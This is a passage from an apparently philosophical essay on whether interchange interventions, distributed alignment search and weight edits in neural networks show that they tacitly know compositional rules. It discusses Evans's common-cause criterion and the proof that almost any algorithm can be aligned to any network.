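|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *I* | 0 | 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | No |
| *she* | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | Yes |
| *they* | 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | No |
| *we* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The network is right every time. Suppose that unit 1 holds person and unit 2 holds number. With *I* as the base and *she* as the source, swapping person should give a third-person singular subject, so the algorithm predicts *-s*. Copying unit 1's activation from *she* to *I* gives activations of 0.60 and 0.94. They sum to 1.54, and the network does not add *-s*.

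The prediction fails because each unit mixes person with number. If we plot the hidden states with unit 1 on the horizontal axis and unit 2 on the vertical, the network has rotated the inputs by 20 degrees. Rotating the points back by 20 degrees gives new coordinates, in which *I* is (0, 1) and *she* is (1, 1). The first coordinate now holds only person and the second only number. Replacing the first coordinate of *I* with that of *she* gives (1, 1). Rotating this point forward again gives activations of 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, and the network adds *-s*. In the new coordinates, every possible swap of person or number gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

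An *alignment map* is an invertible function that redescribes a hidden state in new coordinates. In the example, the map is a rotation, and each new coordinate corresponds to a direction in activation space instead of a single unit. In general, we don't know in advance which rotation to use.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues devised *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to learn the rotation. For one variable, it works like this:

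1. Choose a variable of the algorithm, such as Number, and a hidden state that might hold it. Choose also how many coordinates, *k*, to allot to the variable.
2. Set up an orthogonal matrix *R* with arbitrary starting values. Multiplying a hidden state by an orthogonal matrix turns it, and may reflect it, but never stretches it. A hidden state of 768 numbers needs a matrix of 768 × 768.
3. Take a base and a source, compute their hidden states and multiply both by *R*. Replace the first *k* coordinates of the base with those of the source and leave the others alone. Undo the rotation and let the network finish.
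4. Work out the algorithm's output for the same swap. Adjust *R* slightly so that the network gives this output a higher probability. The network's weights stay as they were.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 over many pairs until the IIA stops improving. Then measure it on pairs that played no part in the training.

To align two variables at once, the experimenter gives each its own block of coordinates and may take their values from different sources. DAS learns only the rotation, so she chooses the layer and *k* by trial and error, repeating the procedure for each choice. The result can depend on the starting values, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran each search three times and kept the best result.

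The training in step 4 uses the algorithm's predictions, so DAS searches for an alignment that makes a given algorithm fit and cannot propose an algorithm itself. The rotation also limits what DAS can find. A network might store a variable in a way that no rotation separates from the rest, and a more flexible map might succeed there.

### The hierarchical-equality experiment

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is two pairs of objects, (*w*, *x*) and (*y*, *z*). The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise, so *AABB* and *ABCD* are true and *ABCC* is false. They trained a small three-layer network on 1.92 million examples, representing each object as a random list of numbers. The network reached 100% accuracy, even on objects that were not in its training data.

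The obvious algorithm checks whether *w* = *x*, checks whether *y* = *z*, and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues also tried two alternatives, each of which computes a single intermediate variable and leaves the rest to the last step. The variable is whether *w* = *x* in one and the identity of *w* in the other. All three algorithms give the right answer for every input, so they are extensionally equivalent. The table gives the best IIA that DAS reached for each algorithm in each layer, across networks with 16 and 32 units per layer and several values of *k*. It also gives the best result in layer 1 from a search that swapped groups of neighbouring units.

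| Intermediate variables | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Groups of units, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether *w* = *x* and whether *y* = *z* | 100% | 67% | 53% | 60% |
| Whether *w* = *x* | 99% | 65% | 50% | 64% |
| Identity of *w* | 52% | 55% | 52% | 50% |

Half of the answers are true, so guessing would score about 50%. At layer 1 the network behaves as if it holds the two equalities, and the search over groups of units would have missed this almost entirely. The algorithm with one equality also succeeds, as expected, since a network that holds both equalities also holds the first. By layer 2 the scores fall, probably because the network has begun to combine the two results. The perfect score came from the network with 16 units, when each equality had eight coordinates. With one coordinate each, the IIA was 88%.

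Geiger and colleagues computed these scores on the same pairs they used to train the rotation, which tends to inflate them. Here the effect is probably small, because they had 640,000 pairs and a matrix of at most 32 × 32. A network that stores *w* and *x* themselves and compares them later could also get a perfect IIA for "whether *w* = *x*", because copying both objects from the source would also copy whether they are equal. Geiger and colleagues therefore looked for a part of the first equality's coordinates that held the identity of *w*. They got an IIA of about 51%, which is chance, and concluded that the network represents the equality itself.

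The same check had a different result in their other experiment. They trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ by one word, as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with *car*. DAS found coordinates at layer 9 that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word entails the second, with an IIA of 100%. But half of those coordinates behaved like a variable for the identity of one word, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. Apparently, what looked like a representation of entailment was a pair of word representations. The same could happen with a rule of grammar. If a hidden state stored the noun *keys*, copying the whole state would make the verb plural even if the network had no representation of plural subjects in general.

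### What an IIA of 80% means

IIA is rarely perfect for language models. Geiger and colleagues treat a lower score as a measure of approximate abstraction, so at 80% the algorithm correctly predicts the network's response to four swaps in five. How good that is depends on how often the prediction would hold if we swapped nothing. In the network for *-s*, four subjects give 16 pairs of base and source. If we align person with unit 1, which we know to be the wrong alignment, 15 of the 16 swaps still come out as predicted, for an IIA of 94%. The only failure is the swap from *she* to *I*. But 12 of the 16 would pass even if we swapped nothing, because in those cases the algorithm predicts the verb form that the base already has. An IIA of 80% on this task would be barely better than the 75% we would get by swapping nothing, whereas in the hierarchical-equality task it would be well above the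 50% expected from guessing.

The experimenter can deal with this by reporting what an inert swap would score, or by counting only pairs for which the algorithm predicts a change. Geiger and colleagues did the latter in 2021, using a task that asks whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences combine words like *every*, *no* and *not* with nouns, verbs and modifiers. A known algorithm solves the task by working out the relation between matching words, then matching phrases, and finally the whole sentences. BERT answered 88% of the hard test questions correctly, while an older kind of network answered 46% correctly.

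Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 questions that the network had answered correctly and, for each type of phrase, tried all million ordered pairs. Since some swaps failed, they searched for the largest set of questions in which every swap succeeded and at least one swap changed the answer. For nearly every type of phrase, they found a sizeable set for BERT and a much smaller one for the other network.

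A network can have an average interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 80% in two different ways. It might handle four-fifths of the sentences exactly as the algorithm does and the rest by some other means, or its failures might be scattered, so that it treats no sizeable group of sentences consistently. This matters for Evans's criterion because the first network might have a single state behind its response to most of the sentences that a rule covers, while the second might have no such state for any of them. Finding a sizeable set of sentences without failures would distinguish the two cases, as would breaking down IIA by type of subject.

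A low score may mean that the network does not implement the algorithm, that it implements it in another layer, or that the search stopped at a poor rotation. Comparing algorithms at the same location is therefore more reliable than interpreting a single score, and Geiger and colleagues recommend reading the scores mainly as a ranking.

### How the test differs from probing

A *probe* is a program that learns to recover a property, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, from hidden states. Geiger and colleagues constructed a case in which a probe perfectly recovers information that has no effect on the network's output. The network receives three numbers and outputs their sum. Its three hidden units hold the sum of the first two numbers, the third number, and the sum of all three. The network copies the total to its output and doesn't use the other two units.

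A probe can read the sum of the first two numbers off one unit of the network and the third number off another, which supports the hypothesis that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. An interchange intervention gives evidence against it. Under this hypothesis, running the network on the base input (1, 2, 3) with the sum unit set to its value on the source input (4, 5, 6) should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The swap changes the unit from 3 to 9, but the output stays at 6.

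Trained networks also contain information that they don't use. In the 2021 experiment, probes could recover the relation between the objects of the two sentences from almost every location Geiger and colleagues examined, but swaps changed the answer as predicted at only a few of them.

Like probing, DAS trains something to reach a high score. A probe's answer comes from the trained program, whereas in DAS the answer comes from the network's own later layers, so a swap can succeed only by affecting what the network does. Even so, a search over rotations might find directions that happen to push the output the right way. Researchers check a probe by training it on arbitrary labels and seeing how well it does. Geiger and colleagues made a comparable check on DAS by running it on networks with random weights, which answered the hierarchical-equality questions no better than chance.

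In small random networks, DAS could not raise the IIA above chance, which supports Geiger and colleagues' conclusion that DAS cannot construct new behaviour out of random structure. But when they made the hidden layer orders of magnitude larger than the 16 numbers of the input, the IIA rose. These larger networks had learned nothing about equality, yet with enough units to search through, DAS found directions that made them respond more like the algorithm. This does not undermine the main result, because the trained networks in the experiment had only 16 or 32 units per layer.

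## Whether a successful interchange intervention reveals a common cause

Suppose that a network interprets all 100 sentences of Evans's language correctly, and that the coordinates DAS finds for the name have an IIA of 100%. It is tempting to conclude that the network meets the common-cause condition, so that one state helps to explain its responses to *Fa*, *Ga* and the other eight sentences that contain *a*. This conclusion needs four premises:

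- The same part of the hidden state carries the name, whichever sentence the network is processing.
- Changing that part changes the network's interpretation of every sentence as T2 predicts.
- The later layers use that part in the same way for every sentence.
- The structure belongs to the network, and the alignment map does not supply it.

Successful interchange interventions are good evidence that the network always stores the name in the same place, because the experimenter uses the same coordinates for every pair of sentences. If the network encoded *b* differently next to *G* than next to *F*, copying the name from *Gb* into *Fa* would give the later layers a pattern that they never normally receive with *F*. They would process the result as "Harry is bald" only by luck.

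IIA directly measures the effects of changing the name, at least for the pairs tested. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) follow James Woodward in explaining causation in terms of interventions. X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while all other variables stay fixed. By this standard, a swap that changes the output as predicted shows that the swapped part is one of its causes. Millière and Buckner also list three conditions that philosophers usually place on representation. A state must carry information about something, influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be able to misrepresent. A probe can establish only that a state carries information. A swap can also establish the other two conditions, because it makes the network process *Fa* with a state that carries *b*, and the network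 then misinterprets the sentence in the way we would expect from that mistake.

We learn much less about whether the later layers use the name in the same way each time. Imagine a network with ten separate circuits after the hidden state, one for each predicate, each with its own connection from the unit for *a* to John. Every swap of the name succeeds, because each circuit handles the new name correctly. But the network stores the fact that *a* denotes John ten times, and changing the connection in the circuit for *F* would affect only its interpretation of *Fa*.

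This possibility is realistic because language models often reach an answer by several routes at once, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) report in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism puts the sum at roughly 92, another gives its last two digits as 95, and another gives its last digit as 5. For the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one route responds to *plays* and *sport* and favours sports in general, while another responds to the name and favours basketball. Researchers have also found a circuit that correctly judges whether an argument is valid from its logical form, but mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the statements often outweigh it. A language model could likewise contain a general rule for agreement and still choose many of its verbs by other means. A swap that changes the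 output therefore identifies one contributor, and the others may work differently for different sentences.

### Two networks for Evans's language

Two networks that interpret Evans's language perfectly illustrate how much depends on the alignment map. Each receives a sentence as two words, a name and a predicate.

The *word network* has 20 hidden units, one for each name and one for each predicate. When it receives *Fa*, the units for *a* and *F* have activation 1 and the other 18 have activation 0. In a final step, the network finds the most active name unit and the most active predicate unit, follows a connection from each (here, from *a* to John and from *F* to baldness), and combines the two.

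The *sentence network* has 100 hidden units, one for each sentence. When it receives *Fa*, the unit for *Fa* has activation 1 and the other 99 have activation 0. In its final step, the network finds the most active unit and follows that unit's connection to a complete truth condition, in this case that John is bald.

The word network has the structure of T2 and the sentence network has the structure of T1. They respond identically to all 100 sentences, but damage affects them differently. If we disable the unit for *a* in the word network, it can no longer identify whom *Fa*, *Ga* and the other eight sentences with *a* are about. If we disable the unit for *Fa* in the sentence network, it fails on that sentence but still handles the other 99. So the responses to the sentences with *a* have a common cause in the word network but not in the sentence network.

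We test whether each network implements T2 by swapping the name. With 100 bases and 100 sources, there are 10,000 swaps. The baseline is 10%, because the source and base have the same name in one pair out of ten, and a swap that did nothing would succeed on those pairs. In the word network, we copy the activations of the ten name units from the source to the base. With *Fa* as the base and *Gb* as the source, the units for *b* and *F* are then active, and the network gives "Harry is bald". All 10,000 swaps succeed without re-describing the hidden state.

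The sentence network has no name units, but a suitable alignment map can create them. Suppose the names and the predicates are each numbered from 1 to 10, so that *Fa* is name 1 with predicate 1 and *Gb* is name 2 with predicate 2. The hidden state for *Fa* is a list of 100 numbers, with a 1 in the place for *Fa* and zeros elsewhere. The map turns it into (1, 1, 0, …, 0), where the first number stands for the name and the second for the predicate. It turns the hidden state for *Gb* into (2, 2, 0, …, 0), and treats the other 98 sentences in the same way. It also turns each of these new lists back into the matching hidden state, and leaves every other list as it is. The map is therefore invertible, because applying it twice always restores the original list.

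To swap the name, we copy the first coordinate, which changes (1, 1, 0, …, 0) into (2, 1, 0, …, 0), or name 2 with predicate 1. Undoing the map gives the hidden state for *Fb*, and the network outputs "Harry is bald". The same happens for every pair, so the sentence network also has an IIA of 100% for T2.

Nothing about the sentence network has changed. It still has 100 separate states, and damage to one of them still costs one sentence. The map is in effect a table with 100 entries, which specifies the name and the predicate that go with each unit, and we wrote that table using our knowledge of the language. We could just as well have sorted the sentences at random into ten groups of ten, and numbered the sentences within each group. A theory whose variables were "group" and "number within the group", and whose final step looked up the truth condition, would get an IIA of 100% too. No one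 would conclude that the network has a common cause for ten sentences that we picked out of a hat. (A general theorem extends the point to almost any algorithm and network.)

Davies's speaker with 100 compartments in a grid presents a similar problem. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* gives Davies's diagnosis that the supply lines are not sensitive to the information in the compartments. But the supply lines are at least part of the speaker and do make ten sentences fail together, whereas in the sentence network the grouping by name exists only in the table.

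### Swapping a direction for each name

Restricting the map to rotations, as DAS does, makes a difference. In the sentence network, the most natural direction for the name *a* has a 1 for each of the ten units for sentences that contain *a* and a 0 for the rest. The directions for the ten names are at right angles to one another, so a rotation can turn them into ten coordinates. The name part of a hidden state is the part that lies along these directions. For *Fa*, this part spreads the activation of 1 evenly over the ten units for sentences with *a*, giving each 0.1. The table shows what happens when we replace the name part of *Fa* with that of *Gb*.

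| Units | *Fa* before the swap | Name part of *Fa* | Name part of *Gb* | *Fa* after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fa* | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The nine other sentences with *a* | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| The ten sentences with *b* | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The other 80 sentences | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unit for *Fa* remains by far the most active, so the network still outputs "John is bald", whereas T2 predicts "Harry is bald". The swap gives the output T2 predicts only when the base and the source have the same name, so the IIA is 10%, the same as with no swap.

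Other rotations may do better, but none can reach 100%. When the two sentences differ in both name and predicate, as *Fa* and *Gb* do, a swap succeeds only if the unit for *Fb* ends up more active than the units for *Fa* and *Gb*. The activations of the base's unit and the source's unit add up to 1 on average over these swaps, whatever the rotation and the number of coordinates. If every swap succeeded, the unit for the right sentence would therefore have an average activation above 0.5, but its average can never exceed 0.1.

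In this example, restricting the map to rotations gives the right verdict on both networks. The unrestricted map gets the sentence network wrong because the map itself can sort the sentences by name.

The choice of layer also matters. Both networks receive the name as a separate word, so an experimenter could replace *a* with *b* before the hidden layer. The sentence network would then pass every test of T2, even without an alignment map, because it would be interpreting *Fb*. In a language model, swapping first-layer activations at the name's position is close to changing the word itself. A successful swap there shows mainly that the model handles both sentences correctly, which we could learn by giving it both sentences.

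### Passing activations and standing states

Evans's condition also concerns lasting physical states, which interchange interventions do not change. As Wright describes Evans's view, these states constitute a speaker's dispositions and must last from one sentence to the next. In a network, the weights last in this way, but the activations do not. Beckmann and Queloz likewise hold that the features a model has learned to recognise are in its weights, and that activations only make them evident.

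When the word network interprets *Fa* and later *Ga*, the unit for *a* becomes active twice, and these activations are separate events. The two interpretations share the wiring that makes the unit respond to *a* and that leads from the unit to John. An interchange intervention changes an activation but not the wiring.

A swap overrides whatever the network did to arrive at the value it replaces, so even if every swap succeeds, only the wiring after that point has been tested. A *hybrid network*, for example, could have the 100 units of the sentence network in its first hidden layer and the 20 units of the word network in its second. The unit for *Fa* switches on the units for *a* and *F*, the unit for *Ga* switches on the units for *a* and *G*, and so on. If we swap the ten name units in the second layer, T2 gets an IIA of 100%, without any alignment map. Yet the network has learned ten separate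 connections to the unit for *a*, one from the unit for each sentence that contains *a*. It could not handle an eleventh sentence with *a* until it acquired a unit for that sentence.

The hybrid network stores only once that the unit for *a* stands for John, so it has a common cause for that part of the rule, but not for the part that leads from the word to the unit. Similarly, in grammar, swapping the number of a subject can show that one state determines the verb in every sentence, but not whether the network computes number by a general rule or has memorized it separately for each noun phrase.

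Beckmann and Queloz describe a trained network that may be similar. Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without receiving the rules or a picture of the board. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that its hidden states encode the state of every square. When they edited a hidden state to change a square, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. This is strong evidence that the encoded board is a cause of its predictions. But preliminary work by other researchers suggests that the model relies on many independent local rules, including one that applies only if a player has just placed a piece on square A4 and the neighbouring squares are in a particular state. The edits would succeed whether the network worked out the board by one general procedure or by hundreds of such rules.

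### Interventions on mechanisms

The hard interventions in the last section set a variable to a value for a single run. An *intervention on a mechanism* instead replaces the function that computes the variable. In the algorithm that chooses between *is*, *are*, *was* and *were*, setting Number to plural for "Yesterday the key" affects only that run. We could instead replace the function for Number with one that gives plural for *key*. Number would still depend on the noun, but until we restored the function, the algorithm would give *were* after "Yesterday the key" and *are* after "Today the key".

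Interventions on mechanisms are closer to the evidence that Evans and Davies had in mind. A patient who stops understanding *Fa* and a speaker who changes her mind about what *a* denotes have both changed in lasting ways that affect how they interpret later sentences. The corresponding experiment on a neural network is to change some weights, run the network on every sentence the rule covers, and compare the results with those of an algorithm whose function we have replaced in the matching way. The table compares the three networks.

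| | Word network | Sentence network | Hybrid network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences lost when we disable one hidden unit | Ten | One | One in the first layer, ten in the second |
| IIA for T2 without a non-linear map | 100% | 10%, with a direction for each name | 100% in the second layer |
| Connections to redirect so that *a* denotes Harry | One | Ten | One |
| Combines words it knows into a sentence it has never encountered | Yes | No | No |

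The word network passes every test. The hybrid network passes the interchange and revision tests but can't interpret a new sentence, so a single kind of evidence may mislead. Only the tests on the first layer and on new sentences reveal the list of 100 items it relies on.

Neural networks sometimes replace a memorised list of answers with a rule during training. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, a network with the same basic design as a language model, to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, so 55 + 71 makes 13. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all of these right too. It had developed a circuit that represents numbers as angles and adds them by rotation. The change occurred only when the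 training penalised large weights, which encourages a network to discard memorised answers.

The network gave the same answers to the sums in its training data before and after the change, so those answers could not show how it worked them out. Nanda and colleagues distinguished the two methods by disabling parts of the network at different points in training. They disabled the adding circuit to measure how well the network did by memory, and everything else to measure how well the circuit did alone. They found that the circuit formed first, and that accuracy on new sums became almost perfect when the network later discarded the memorised answers. In the meantime it had both a list and a rule, and either could have contributed to the same answer. Evans's question of which theory a speaker tacitly knows assumes that there is one answer at any given time, but there may have been two for the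 network during this period.

### Editing facts in a language model

Budding relaxes only Davies's condition about a shared physical property, so her case still depends on showing that language models contain common mechanisms. Her main evidence is an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a model's weights so that it located the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. Changing the weights intervenes on a mechanism, so the experiment bears more directly on causal systematicity than swapping activations would.

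Meng and colleagues chose which weights to change by using *causal tracing*, which disrupts the model's activations until it no longer gives the right answer, then restores them piece by piece to find out which ones bring the answer back. The results pointed to certain modules in the middle layers that process each word position separately. Meng and colleagues suggested that such a module works like a dictionary. It receives a list of numbers that identifies the subject (the key) and returns a list that contains what the model has stored about the subject (the value). Their edit makes the module return a new value for the key that the model computes at the last word of the subject, in this case *Tower*.

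We can see why such an edit might spread from the simplest version of it. If a module multiplies the key *k* by a matrix of weights *W*, it returns the value *Wk*. To make it return a new value *v*\* for this key, we can change the weights to

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*) *k*ᵀ / (*k* · *k*)

For any other key *x*, the module then returns

*W*′*x* = *Wx* + (*v*\* − *Wk*) × (*k* · *x*) / (*k* · *k*)

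The last fraction is 1 when *x* is the same as *k*, close to 1 when they are very similar, and 0 when they are at right angles. So a paraphrase that gives the module nearly the same key will get nearly the whole change, and a prompt about something unrelated will get almost none. This fits Budding's view that similar inputs can share a mechanism.

Meng and colleagues measured both effects as *generalisation*, how often the edit carries over to prompts with the same meaning, and *specificity*, how often it leaves unrelated prompts alone. Budding points out that both would be 100% in a network that was causally systematic for every input. The results were high but not perfect. She suggests that some edits may have missed the common factor, or that the network does not keep its common factors fully separate, since the same units can take part in many processes. She also notes that the model,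 GPT-J, is an early one.

Budding acknowledges a more serious difficulty with her case. Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits where causal tracing had located the fact. Millière and Buckner explain that causal tracing and interchange intervention are names for the same basic method, transferring activations from one run to another. Hase's result therefore suggests that finding the activations that carry a piece of information does not tell us which weights to change. Budding infers that causal tracing may not reliably locate the common causal factors, and that a model might spread such a factor over several layers.

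If a model does spread a fact over several layers, we have to decide whether the weights involved together count as one state, a question Wright thought Evans had left open. Wright's own proposal doesn't require a separate state for each item of information, but it may not avoid the question, since Alexander Miller's *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) defends the view that the proposal presupposes Davies's mirror constraint.

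An edit can also create a common cause. Suppose we insert a step into the sentence network that turns the word *a* into *b* before it reaches the hidden units. The network will now interpret all ten sentences with *a* as being about Harry and will interpret the other 90 as before. This is a perfect edit by the two measures of Meng and colleagues. But before the edit, the network had ten unrelated states for the ten sentences, and we could change them all at once only because the sentences share a word. The prompts about the Eiffel Tower also share words, so some of the generalisation may come from the name rather than from a single stored fact. The model's mention of the Brandenburg Gate on a walk to the tower is better evidence, because it shows that the edited location affects what the model writes about other things.

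Budding therefore asks whether researchers' interventions on networks should be interpreted causally at all, and recommends applying Woodward's criteria for a proper intervention. Her doctoral thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?* (2025), uses Woodward's account to set out what an experiment must show before we can attribute tacit knowledge to a model. She evaluates two existing methods by these criteria and concludes that there is convincing but preliminary evidence that at least one of them identifies tacit knowledge.

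A similar experiment on grammar could avoid the problem of shared words. The experimenter could change a model's weights so that it gives a singular verb after *keys*, and then test plural subjects not used in the edit, such as *students* and *senators*. If their verbs also became singular, the edit would have affected something that plural subjects have in common. She would then need to try the same edit in other layers. If it worked equally well there, as it did for Hase and colleagues, we still wouldn't know which weights had produced the plural verbs before the edit.

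## The proof that any algorithm can be aligned to any network

The alignment map that made the sentence network pass the test for T2 was a table we wrote ourselves. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that such a map exists for almost any network. If a network and an algorithm both solve a task, and four further assumptions hold, then some alignment map makes every interchange intervention give the output that the algorithm predicts, even if the network works in a completely different way.

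### The five assumptions

The proof needs these assumptions:

1. *Countable inputs*: we could list all the possible inputs one after another, though the list may never end.
2. *No lost information*: two different inputs never produce the same hidden state, at any layer.
3. *Reachable outputs*: at every layer, and for every output, some hidden state makes the remaining layers give that output.
4. *Matching order*: each variable of the algorithm can have a unit to itself, with variables that the algorithm computes earlier in earlier layers, and every layer still has at least one unit to spare.
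5. *A solved task*: the network gives the right output for every input.

### Building the map

Suppose that a network completes "Today the key", "Today the keys", "Yesterday the key" and "Yesterday the keys" with the right verb, and that one of its layers has only two units, so that each hidden state is a pair of numbers. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, Number, and chooses the verb from Number and the day. We can align the two as follows:

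1. Give new coordinates to the hidden states that the prompts produce, so that no two states share a value in either coordinate. Here the four states become (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), in the order of the prompts above. Either coordinate alone now identifies the prompt. This needs assumption 2, because two prompts with the same hidden state would have to share their coordinates. It works even for infinitely many inputs, because the states are countable and there are more real numbers than any list can hold.
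2. Assign the first coordinate to Number and keep the second as a spare. The algorithm tells us how to translate the first coordinate: 1 and 3 mean singular, and 2 and 4 mean plural.
3. Take a swap, for example with "Yesterday the key" as the base and "Today the keys" as the source. Copying the first coordinate turns (3, 3) into (2, 3). No prompt produces this pair, so we are still free to decide which hidden state it stands for. The pair also contains all we need to work out the algorithm's prediction. The 2 means plural and the 3 identifies a base about yesterday, so the verb should be *were*.
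4. Find a hidden state from which the remaining layers give *were*. Assumption 3 guarantees that there is one. Small changes to a hidden state have only small effects on the output, so the states very close to it give *were* too, and we can always find one that we have not used yet. Let (2, 3) stand for that state.
5. Do the same for every other new pair, then extend the map to the remaining hidden states so that it is invertible everywhere.

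If the algorithm has variables in later layers, the proof repeats the procedure there. The spare coordinate carries a full record of the base and any earlier swaps. Later layers must preserve this record, so assumption 2 has to hold for the hidden states that swaps create as well as those that inputs produce.

The table gives the verb the network produces for each pair of coordinates, with the first coordinate from the source and the spare one from the base.

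| First coordinate | Spare 1 (*Today the key*) | Spare 2 (*Today the keys*) | Spare 3 (*Yesterday the key*) | Spare 4 (*Yesterday the keys*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (singular) | *is* | *is* | *was* | *was* |
| 2 (plural) | *are* | *are* | *were* | *were* |
| 3 (singular) | *is* | *is* | *was* | *was* |
| 4 (plural) | *are* | *are* | *were* | *were* |

All 16 swaps succeed, but the network determines only the four verbs on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, and we chose the other twelve. With 1,000 prompts, the network would determine the verbs for 1,000 of the million pairs.

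We could instead have chosen an algorithm with a variable called Flag, which is on for "Today the keys" and "Yesterday the key" and off for the other two prompts. With Flag off, the verb is *is* for today and *were* for yesterday, and with Flag on it is *are* for today and *was* for yesterday. This algorithm also gets all four prompts right. But Flag is on for both prompts in the swap above, so the algorithm predicts that the verb stays *was*. The network passes this test if we let (2, 3) stand for a hidden state that leads to *was*. The same network, with the same four coordinates for its prompts, then has an IIA of 100% for this algorithm too, even though no linguist would propose it as a rule of grammar.

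### Which assumptions language models meet

Language models meet the assumption about countable inputs, since we can list all finite strings of tokens, starting with the shortest.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely loses no information about its input. Two inputs can produce the same hidden state only if some weight takes one exact value, and a weight drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of doing so. The proof does not cover trained models, because training changes the weights. For those, Sutter and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by John Morris and colleagues that the list of numbers a model computes for a text reveals almost as much as the text itself.

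The proof has two further gaps. It covers the combined activations at all word positions in a layer, whereas experimenters often swap activations at one position, where Sutter and colleagues only conjecture that the same result holds. It also ignores rounding. A computer stores each number with finitely many digits, so the hidden state at one position has finitely many possible values and cannot distinguish infinitely many sentences. Neither gap makes the result much less of a problem for experimenters, because any actual test uses a finite set of sentences, and a modern hidden state has more than enough possible values to distinguish them.

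The assumption that the network can reach every output could fail, because some models can never rank certain tokens first, whatever the hidden state. Andreas Grivas and colleagues found that this is rare in practice. It hardly matters in tests of grammar, because each verb that the algorithm can predict is normally the correct answer to some prompt. If the network answers those prompts correctly, it reaches every output that the proof requires.

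The only assumption that excludes some algorithms is that their steps must match the order of the network's layers. Models have plenty of units per layer, but an algorithm with 50 steps that each depend on the previous one does not fit into twelve layers. This could exclude a grammar that builds long sentences one word at a time, but not the short computations that researchers usually test.

No language model solves every task perfectly, so experimenters often keep only the prompts that the model gets right. The proof requires correct answers only for runs without a swap, because an invertible map has to return an unaltered hidden state unchanged. When we swap between different prompts, we choose the resulting hidden state, so a network that fails the task could still pass nearly every swap.

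### Searching for the maps

The proof shows that a map exists but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues searched with three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the hidden state as it is and assigns groups of units to the variables. The linear map is the rotation that DAS learns. The non-linear map is a reversible network. It splits the list of activations in two, adds numbers computed from the second half to the first, then adds numbers computed from the updated first half to the second, and repeats this over several layers. Subtracting the same numbers in the opposite order recovers the original list, so the map is invertible no matter how complicated the computation of those numbers is.

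They first repeated the hierarchical-equality experiment, in which a small network is given two pairs of objects and must answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The network had three layers of 16 units and was more than 99% accurate. They trained each map on 1.28 million swaps, measured the IIA on 10,000 others, and reported the best of ten runs. The identity map generally did worst. With rotations, the IIA for the two equalities fell in the later layers, as it had in the original experiment. With reversible networks, it was close to 100% in every layer. So the fall, which had seemed to show where the network combines the two equalities into an answer, depends on considering only rotations.

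They then tried networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about equality. The most complex reversible network reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer, where guessing would give about 50%. As the networks trained, simpler maps gradually reached similar accuracy.

For one algorithm, whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object, *w*, IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists if the assumptions hold. Sutter and colleagues found no lost information, since 1.28 million random inputs all produced different hidden states. They concluded that the reversible network was too simple to learn the map. When they trained it on the full 1.28 million swaps, it did not exceed 55% even on those swaps, but with only 1,000 training swaps, it got over 99% of them right.

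The trained network also makes the map harder to learn, because it gives similar hidden states to inputs that need the same answer. In its third layer, the smallest distance between the hidden states of two inputs with different answers was about 270 times the smallest distance for two inputs with the same answer. In the input, the ratio was about two. A map for the identity of *w* therefore has to separate states that are almost the same. Limiting the complexity of the map here excluded an algorithm that we have independent reason to doubt, but nobody had chosen the limit for that purpose.

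In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues decided beforehand which algorithm each network would use. The input is three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does. One algorithm works out whether the left and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and right pairs both match, then answers "true" if either is the case. The other works out whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair does, then answers "true" if both are the case. The two algorithms are extensionally equivalent.

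They trained one network to use the first algorithm by running swaps as in DAS, but adjusting the network's weights instead of the map, until 12 chosen units in the second layer behaved like each variable. They trained a second network to use the other algorithm. The table gives the IIA in the second layer. A swap that had no effect would score about 50%.

| Algorithm the network learned | IIA for that algorithm, rotation | IIA for its rival, rotation | IIA for both, reversible network |
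|---|---|---|---|
| Two conjunctions first | about 100% | about 75% | nearly 100% |
| Middle pair and outer pairs first | about 100% | about 65% | nearly 100% |

Like Quine's Danish boys, each of these networks was taught one of two equivalent sets of rules. Rotations reveal which set each network learned, but the more flexible map does not.

For language models, Sutter and colleagues used the indirect object identification task. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should answer *Juana*. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and it answers with the other person's name. If we take the variable's value from a source in which the first person is the giver, the algorithm predicts the second name, so the model should say that Kristi gave the mango to Kristi.

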